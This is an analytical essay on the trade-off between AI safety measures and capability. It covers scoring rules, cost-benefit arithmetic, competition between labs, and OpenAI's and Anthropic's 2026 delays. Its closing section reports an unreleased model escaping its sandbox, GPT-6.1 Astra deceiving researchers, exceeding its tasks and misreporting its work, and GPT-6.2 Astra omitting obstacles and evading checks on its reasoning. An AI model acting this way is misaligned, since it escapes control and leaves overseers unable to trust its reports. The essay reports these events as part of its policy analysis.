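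One way to choose a threshold like the 98% is to copy what others already achieve. The research organisation FAR.AI published a "Minimal Standard for Safeguards" with *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), and built it entirely from defences that AI companies already use. The industry group MLCommons grades chat models against a reference set of available models, and warns in its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* that a good grade doesn't mean a system is free of risk. A standard set this way is clearly achievable, but it will be low if the whole industry is careless.

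QA-LIGN builds a related rule into training. The judge's answers produce three scores between −1 and 1, for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the basic reward is

$$r = \min\left(s_{\text{harmless}},\ \frac{s_{\text{helpful}} + s_{\text{honest}} + s_{\text{harmless}}}{3}\right)$$

Suppose an answer scores 1 for helpfulness, 1 for honesty and −0.5 for harmlessness. The average is 0.5, but the reward is −0.5. A harmful answer's reward can't exceed its harmlessness score, however helpful the answer is. Once an answer is harmless enough, its reward is the average, so being more helpful still raises the reward. This avoids the main defect of a bare floor, at least during training.

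#### A weighted score

The developer can also combine the two measurements. If refusals get a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, the total is

$$\text{total} = w \times \text{refusal rate} + (1-w) \times \text{benchmark score}$$

Moving from A to B gains 5 points of refusals and loses 4 points of capability, so B scores higher than A if $5w > 4(1-w)$, or $w > 4/9$. By the same method, A scores higher than the baseline if $w > 1/5$. If $w$ is below 1/5, the developer would keep the baseline.

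Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index, a weighted score, on December 1, 2026. The index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of similar harmless requests that it answers (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). It draws on five tests, including versions of FORTRESS and OR-Bench and a new one that uses common tricks for getting around refusals.

The company calls the combination a "refusal-weighted mean", so refusing harmful requests counts for more than answering harmless ones. In the invented example, the formula leads to choosing B whenever refusal gets more than 4/9 of the weight, which includes any weighting that gives it more than half.

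Artificial Analysis defends the extra weight on the grounds that the first version of the index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out matters of judgement, such as bias and manipulation, and issues that depend heavily on context, such as privacy. That is a good reason to favour refusals here, and a reason not to copy the weighting for topics such as medicine or security, where many people have honest reasons to ask.

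The index won't detect every loss of usefulness either. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026), NVIDIA, which developed the underlying list of risks with Microsoft, said the index would help teams check that stronger safeguards "preserve useful model behavior". The index can show whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests, but a model that answers all of them loses nothing on that part of the score, even if it has become much worse at maths.

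We can apply the same arithmetic to FORTRESS. If safety is 100 minus the risk score, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 87.0 for safety and 78.9 for answering harmless requests, while o3 scores 84.0 and 92.6. With equal weights, o3 is ahead by about 5 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks higher only if safety gets more than about 82% of the weight. The ranking therefore depends on whether that weight is, say, 75% or 85%, a choice on which few people would have a firm view.

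Even with the weights settled, the kind of average can change the result. HiveTrace ranks safety filters by the *harmonic mean* of the share of safe content they let through and the share of harmful content they catch:

$$H = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

This average falls sharply when either number is low. In the invented example, it gives 84.7 for the baseline, 85.8 for A and 85.3 for B, so A scores highest. The ordinary average with equal weights gives 85, 86.5 and 87, so B scores highest. A developer who wanted a particular answer could choose the formula that gave it, even though both formulas treat safety and capability equally.

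One clear advantage of the harmonic mean is that it gives 0 to a model that refuses everything and scores 0 on the benchmark. An ordinary weighted average with a weight of 0.9 on refusals would give that model 90, which is higher than the baseline's 89.

#### Expected harm against benefit

The last rule asks what the losses and gains are worth. Suppose that the product receives 1,000 harmful requests a month, and that each lost benchmark point costs users $10,000 a month in worse work. Let $h$ be the average harm from answering one harmful request. Compared with the baseline, A stops 40 more harmful requests and costs users $10,000, so it is worthwhile if

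$$40h > \$10{,}000, \quad \text{or} \quad h > \$250$$

B stops 50 more than A and costs $40,000 more, so it is the better choice only if $h$ is more than $800. If $h$ is below $250, the developer should keep the baseline.

This is the weighted score again, with the weight calculated from the consequences. In this example, a harm of $800 per request corresponds to a weight of 4/9, and a harm of $250 to a weight of 1/5. Anyone who picks a weight is therefore guessing at the harm, even if they don't say so. Stating the guess in dollars at least lets other people dispute it.

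As with Fable 5's filters, the weakness is that $h$ depends almost entirely on the unknown chance of a rare catastrophe, so nobody can estimate it precisely enough to tell $250 from $800. The value of a benchmark point is easier to estimate, but it varies between users, and the people the misuse would harm may not be users.

*Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) argues that the risk left after safety measures is acceptable only if it is limited and justified and if people can revise their assessment of it later. These conditions don't require a developer to decide how much capability a gain in safety is worth. Using every available safety method isn't enough to meet them, so a developer who chose A because no better method existed would still have to justify the 6% of harmful requests that A answers. The three conditions are sensible, but without a number for "limited", two people could apply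 them to A and reach opposite conclusions.

### Using the rules together

The rules suit different harms, so a developer could combine them. A floor makes sense for weapons that could kill very large numbers of people, because the harm is too large and too uncertain to weigh against points on a coding test. Among the versions that meet the floor, the developer can pick the most capable one and use a margin for each important task to ensure that no group of users loses too much. Even a rough estimate of harm and benefit can help set the floor and the margins before anyone has seen the results.

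Strict limits can leave the developer with nothing to release. In the example, a 98% floor and a 2-point margin together rule out A, B and the baseline. The developer then has to find a better method, delay the release, or say openly which limit it is relaxing and why.

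## Arguments for and against accepting a loss

A developer has to justify its choice whether it openly relaxes a limit or keeps the limit and releases nothing. The justifications mostly depend on what rivals and customers will do and on how much harm the loss of capability prevents, though some researchers deny that safety has to lower capability at all. OpenAI and Anthropic both had to act on such arguments in 2026 when they decided whether to train and release new models.

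### Methods that companies will use

A safety method protects nobody until a developer uses it. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes two extremes. If aligning a system doesn't reduce its performance, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one, but if alignment eliminates all performance, a developer must choose between an unaligned system and no system.

A safety method that lowers capability less can prevent more harm overall than a more effective one, because more companies may adopt it. Suppose that one method prevents 90% of the harm a model would do, but lowers its capability so much that only companies with 10% of the market adopt it. A second method prevents 40% of the harm, and companies with 80% of the market adopt it. If the harm is spread evenly across the market, the first method prevents 9% of the total and the second prevents 32%.

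The history of RLHF somewhat supports the argument. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) notes that the leading AI companies all adopted RLHF, probably because they had to compete and not because they feared a catastrophe. But RLHF spread because it made chatbots useful, and a company can use it solely to make a model more helpful. Its popularity is therefore weak evidence of whether companies would adopt a method whose only benefit was safety.

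The main objection is that a field which rewards methods for preserving capability may end up with shallow ones. Some evidence supports this. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko worked on models in which a small share of the neurons produced most of the refusals, and O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred steps of retraining usually undo older safeguards. A method that changes little in a model will tend to leave its benchmark scores alone, but an attacker may find it easy to reverse. Such methods will rank highest if researchers judge methods by how little capability is lost.

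However, a durable method can also cause little capability loss. The effects of the biology filter that O'Brien and colleagues applied to the training text withstood far more retraining than that, with no measured damage to unrelated skills. The drawback is that a company has to train the model from scratch. Benchmarks don't measure this drawback, but a company with a finished model might reject the method because of it.

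The calculation with market shares also fails for deliberate misuse. Someone who wants help with a weapon will look for a model without the safeguard, so even a perfect method that covers 80% of the market may prevent very little harm if the other 20% is just as capable. For accidents, such as a coding model deleting a customer's files, each company that adopts the method reduces the harm in proportion to its market share. The adoption argument therefore holds for accidents, but preventing weapons misuse requires the safeguard to cover nearly every model that is capable enough to help, and keeping the loss of capability small may not be enough to achieve that.

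### Competition and common rules

Leike's worry that customers would leave a model with even a 10% tax applies to any company that accepts a loss its rivals avoid. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarises a formal model of this problem, which its writer developed with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu. In the model, competitors divide their spending between safety, which lowers the probability of a disaster, and performance, which makes them more competitive.

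A much simpler invented version shows why the companies might all choose badly. Two companies share a market worth 100. If only one of them neglects safety, its product is better and it takes 60. Each careless company adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cost both companies 100. Their expected results are as follows, with the first company's result first:

| | Second company careful | Second company careless |
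|---|---|---|
| **First company careful** | 50, 50 | 35, 55 |
| **First company careless** | 55, 35 | 40, 40 |

Each company gets 5 more by neglecting safety, whatever the other company does. Both therefore neglect it and get 40 each, although they would have got 50 each if both had been careful.

One way to make care more profitable is to lower the tax. If carelessness won a company less than 5 in extra sales instead of 10, the company would earn more by being careful. The other way is a rule with a penalty of more than 5 for carelessness. Enforcing the rule requires inspectors, and if they catch only half of the careless companies, the penalty has to exceed 10.

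The companies in this example count only their own losses, so the table would be the same if the disaster also caused the public a loss of 10,000. A tax that looks too high to a company can therefore be well worth it for everyone else, which is a good reason for governments to get involved.

Beren Millidge, in *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023), doubted that the market would be competitive enough for small alignment taxes to matter. He expected a few conservative technology companies to settle into a "cosy and slow oligopoly", and pointed out that OpenAI and Google had kept finished models unreleased for months. His prediction has held up poorly. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (November 2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as "locked in a heated battle" for business customers.

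Millidge's other, stronger answer to the competition argument is that governments can require every company to accept the tax, as they do in the nuclear industry. Regulation can stop companies from gaining an advantage by skipping safety steps, but it can't make those steps easy. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* pointed out that even without a rival, each extra step is one more thing to get right.

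Competition can also favour safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls this a "Race to the Top". When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. A company that adopts such practices thus recovers part of its safety tax by attracting better staff.

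In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi replies that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and so encourages others to do the same. If Anthropic's own safety standard is still far too low, as he believes, raising everyone to it doesn't justify the extra speed. He also suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want the job. Amodei's evidence is his own recruiting experience, so others can't easily judge the size of the effect.

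#### How long the tax has to last

A company might be able to bear a heavy safety tax for a year but not for ever. Owen Cotton-Barratt examines this in *Safety tax functions* (2024), which measures the tax as spending on safety as a share of spending on capability. This tax differs from a loss of benchmark points, though the money spent on safety could have bought more capability.

Some safety problems have a lasting solution. Once builders know how to use fire-resistant materials, they can use them in much larger buildings at little extra cost. Other problems grow with the technology, as in computer security, where new systems give attackers new openings. Most technologies probably have both kinds of problem, so the required safety tax rises to a peak while the main problem is unsolved, then falls to a lower, permanent level.

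An agreement that works today could therefore fail later. If companies agreed to spend 10% and the required tax peaked at 40% for two years, the agreement would be adequate before and after the peak but much too weak during it. In his follow-up, *AI safety tax dynamics*, Cotton-Barratt argues that the peak for AI will probably come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. He also thinks particular advances in AI could change the trade-off quickly. These curves illustrate how the problem might behave, and nobody has measured one for AI.

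#### Two proposals for a common rule

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that companies would need safeguards before each step up. Hours earlier, Amodei had asked for a law instead. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* compares the two proposals. Under Amodei's plan, public agencies or licensed testers could block a model's training or deployment, and a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor.

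In the two-company example, Amodei's proposal would provide an inspector and a way to stop a careless company. OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. It would measure capability partly by *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts the next word of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, and outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code. Without an outside check, each company would still have its current incentive to cheat.

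### Whether safety has to lower capability

All of this assumes that safety and capability conflict. Steven Byrnes argues in an essay listed on LessWrong that such trade-offs are inevitable. For example, an AI agent with unrestricted internet access and a budget can do more than one without them, but it can also do more damage. An agent works more slowly if a person has to approve each of its plans. Testing a model uses staff and computers that could have been building the next one. Some testing makes up for this by showing the developers what is wrong with their product, but beyond a certain point further tests only add safety.

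Millidge objects to treating capability as a single quantity that goes up or down. A pretrained model can produce a far wider range of text than a finished chatbot, but most of that range is useless, and customers will willingly give up generality for reliability. He adds that customers today have no use for some dangerous abilities, such as planning over billions of years. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI needs that ability because it kills everyone so that it can eventually fill the universe with paperclips.

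The example is too convenient. The LessWrong commenter replied that planning ability is valuable "all the way from minutes to years", so companies have a reason to keep extending it even if the longest-range planning is worthless. Later events support this. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that one of the main improvements people expected from the model was handling tasks without human help.

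*The case for a negative alignment tax* goes further than Millidge and argues that the best safety methods would make models more capable. It reports a survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, about 65% of whom disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research were mutually exclusive. Its main example is RLHF, which made GPT-4 both safer and far more useful than its pretrained version.

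Whether that counts as a negative tax depends on the baseline. One reader objected that if raters had rewarded only helpfulness, the model would probably have been at least as capable. When judging helpfulness alone, Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers did prefer models trained that way. The essay's defenders answer that refusals explain only a small part of the difference between GPT-4 and its pretrained version. That is true, but a company deciding how cautious to make its chatbot should compare it with a version trained only for helpfulness.

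The essay's second example is OpenAI's o1, a 2024 reasoning model. The essay credits o1's gains to rewarding each step of the model's reasoning, and cites a fourfold improvement on a difficult test of resistance to jailbreaks. But reasoning training alone doesn't make a model safer. In the study by Huang and colleagues, it greatly increased the share of harmful answers. If o1 became safer, its developers probably had to teach it to reason about safety as well.

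Another reader raised a problem that better examples wouldn't solve, which is that alignment research can make today's products more useful on average and still leave a safe version of some future system harder to build than a dangerous one. A third pointed out that the money could have been spent on something else. If a million dollars of alignment work raises a score by 1 point, and the same money spent on ordinary training would have raised it by 3, the company has given up 2 points even though its score went up.

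Safety scores can also make a safety method appear to increase capability. Ren and colleagues warned in *Safetywashing* (2024) that some of these scores mostly track general capability. For example, a test of whether a model avoids common falsehoods partly measures knowledge, so a larger model may do better without any safety work. A method that improves both safety and capability scores may therefore have added only capability.

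A researcher can check for this by estimating how much the extra capability alone would raise the safety score. If ordinary models gain 8 points on a safety test for every 10 points of capability, a method that adds 5 points of capability should also add 4 points of safety. A 4-point gain is then no evidence that the method improves safety beyond its effect on capability. If the gain is 12 points, the extra capability doesn't account for 8 of them.

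Some safety methods probably do have a negative tax, meaning that they improve capability relative to some baselines, and a developer should use these first. But once a developer has adopted every method that improves both safety and capability, the next improvement in safety has to lower capability. Even *The case for a negative alignment tax* accepts that developers will still have to decide whether to make such tradeoffs.

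### When small losses add up

A developer who accepts one small loss may go on to accept nine more. If a method leaves a share $1 - l_i$ of the model's performance and the losses multiply, then $k$ methods leave

$$(1-l_1)(1-l_2)\cdots(1-l_k)$$

Ten methods that each cost 1% leave $0.99^{10}$, or 90.4%.

The losses multiply only if each method damages the model independently of the others. Take a model that can do 1,000 tasks, and ten methods that would each make it fail 1% of them:

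| How the damage overlaps | Tasks the model can still do |
|---|---|
| All ten methods ruin the same tasks | 990 |
| Each method ruins tasks at random | 904 |
| No two methods ruin the same task | 900 |

The total loss from all ten methods could be as small as the loss from one, for example if they all make the model overcautious about the same chemistry questions. The damage could also fall on different skills, as Millidge suggests in the first argument. If each method lowers performance by 1% on only one skill, and that skill is different for each method, someone who uses just one of the ten skills loses at most 1%.

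Methods can also interact, and then none of the three rows applies. OpenAI mixed ordinary text into InstructGPT's training to repair damage from RLHF, and this extra step reduced the total loss of capability. Two methods could also cause a greater loss together than their separate losses combined, if a model can tolerate either change but not both.

The way filters are combined also affects how many harmless requests are blocked. If two independent filters each block 5% of harmless requests, together they block almost 10%. But if the second filter reviews only what the first has flagged, and blocks one in ten of the harmless requests it reviews, the system blocks 0.5% of harmless requests. Anthropic's two-stage classifiers use this kind of design.

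Losses can also accumulate within a single job. An agent that succeeds at 99.5% of its steps has about a 61% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. If a safety method lowers the success rate per step to 99%, the chance of completing all 100 falls to about 37%, so a loss of half a percentage point per step becomes a loss of 24 points over the job. The real effect is smaller because agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes.

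The same arithmetic can support adding more safeguards. If ten independent safeguards each stop half of the harmful requests that reach them, only about one in a thousand gets past all ten. But the first safeguard stops 50 of every 100 harmful requests and the tenth stops about 0.1, while each reduces capability by almost the same amount. Real safeguards are also less independent, because a trick that defeats one may defeat several.

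Developers should test the complete product against a version without any of the safeguards, as well as testing each safeguard alone, because adding up the separate results can't show how the capability losses overlap.

### A loss in proportion to the harm

No single percentage can be the right limit on capability loss both for preventing rude answers and for preventing help with weapons. If a product is worth $100 million a month to its users, and losing 1% of its capability removes 1% of that value, the loss is $1 million a month.

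A method that prevents 10,000 rude answers a month, each doing $5 of harm, saves $50,000 a month, so it is worthwhile only if it reduces the product's capability by less than 0.05%. A method that lowers the monthly chance of a $1 trillion epidemic by one in 100,000 saves an average of $10 million a month, so it would justify a loss of up to 10% in the same product, which is 200 times the first limit.

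This argument is hard to dispute in principle, but someone can use it to defend almost any loss by assuming a large enough risk. If the method lowered the chance of an epidemic by one in 10,000 instead, the same reasoning would justify losing all of the product's value. As with Fable 5's filters, nobody knows the true figure. *Safety tax functions* argues that moderate and strict safety standards tend to require similar spending when engineers understand a danger well, but could require very different amounts for AI, because researchers may have little idea how hard the problem is.

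Judging safeguards by proportion also gives a company a lot of discretion, because it can call a harm grave when a safeguard suits its business and minor when it doesn't. Anthropic cited the gravity of the danger when it secretly weakened Fable 5's help with AI research, and withdrew the measure after users protested. A company that publishes its limits and its reasons before it tests a model has less room to change its mind about which harms are grave.

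A company can also reduce the total loss by applying its most expensive safeguards only to the most dangerous actions. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* uses this to answer the competition argument. If safeguards multiply the cost of an action by 100 but apply to only 0.1% of actions, the system costs about 10% more. The formula $(n-1)p$, which corrected Leike's example, gives 9.9%. The safeguard could be an AI model that developers have vetted more heavily or built to be more transparent. Companies already do something similar when they let a few trusted employees use the bank account and make everyone else submit a request.

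The 10% figure assumes that critical actions use no more computing power than the average action, which may be false. $p$ has to be the share of computing power, and the essay's own example of a critical task, developing advanced language models, takes far more computing power than answering an email. If the critical 0.1% of actions each use ten times as much computing power as the average action, they account for about 1% of the total, and the tax is 99%.

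The company also has to recognise the dangerous actions in advance, and any it misses get no extra protection. But if the danger is confined to biology, a loss on biology questions is much easier to defend than the same loss on all questions.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic had previously promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to the news site Semafor, it no longer promises this when it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. The competition argument is that if a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, a pause loses business and may prevent little harm. But the rival can use the same excuse for not pausing.

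Anthropic still delayed some of its work that year. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article, quotes an October post by Amodei. He wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

OpenAI's delays followed safety failures. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused its most advanced training in August after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September it suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman later said the delays had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage, and complained that a company that slows down can't tell whether others are applying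 similar standards.

Late that month, OpenAI also abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Gangwar, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, saying the model wasn't good enough at staying within what users had authorised or at telling them what work it had done.

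Holding back GPT-6.1 was a real sacrifice, but it doesn't clearly show whether OpenAI would give up capability for safety. Customers don't want a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so a company that cared only about sales might have held it back too. The delay was also short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, about two and a half to seven weeks after customers could have expected GPT-6.1. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI said the new model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI had also resumed training its most capable models, after cutting off their internet access.

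The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, wasn't clearly safer than GPT-6 Astra, which customers already had. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety report, in which OpenAI found that the two performed about equally well on most alignment tests. But GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading checks on its written reasoning. OpenAI also found that it was less resistant to jailbreaks, and adjusted the model's refusals in response.

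Leaving out obstacles is close to one of the faults for which OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1. The new model may still have been better than GPT-6.1 in this respect, since the published comparison is with GPT-6, not GPT-6.1. When OpenAI explained why it dropped GPT-6.1, it didn't give a score that a replacement had to reach, so outsiders can't tell whether the company met its standard or lowered it.

Anthropic announced another delay on November 30. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, at least six weeks later, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models and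 would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future ones. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), which quotes the announcement, points out that moving many researchers from capability work to safety work is also expensive.

A six-week delay is substantial if, as Amodei says, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It would use up almost half of a three-month lead. The research organisation METR estimates that Anthropic is now improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it was a year earlier, so a six-week delay may now lose about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then.

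Anthropic doesn't seem to have had much of a lead. thezvi reports that Epoch's index of AI capabilities put Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra almost level. The company therefore slowed down in roughly the situation where its policy no longer promises a pause. This counts against the strongest version of the competition argument, that no company can slow down alone. It doesn't show that Anthropic would accept a much longer delay, or that it would slow down if it were clearly behind.

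Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can check even this much, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date and Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are ready. The newsletter accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing had already disclosed one of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Anthropic has begun working with independent evaluators inside the company, who might be able to confirm the dates.

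Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, but the rise doesn't show what investors thought of the delay, because a major stock index was adding the company that same day, which forced some funds to buy. Anthropic had warned investors in its filing that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

The delay will last longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its safety work by January. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company also plans to publish a framework on the pace of development by the middle of that month. If Anthropic specifies there what level of safety would justify going ahead, outsiders will be able to judge the next delay against a standard it set beforehand.
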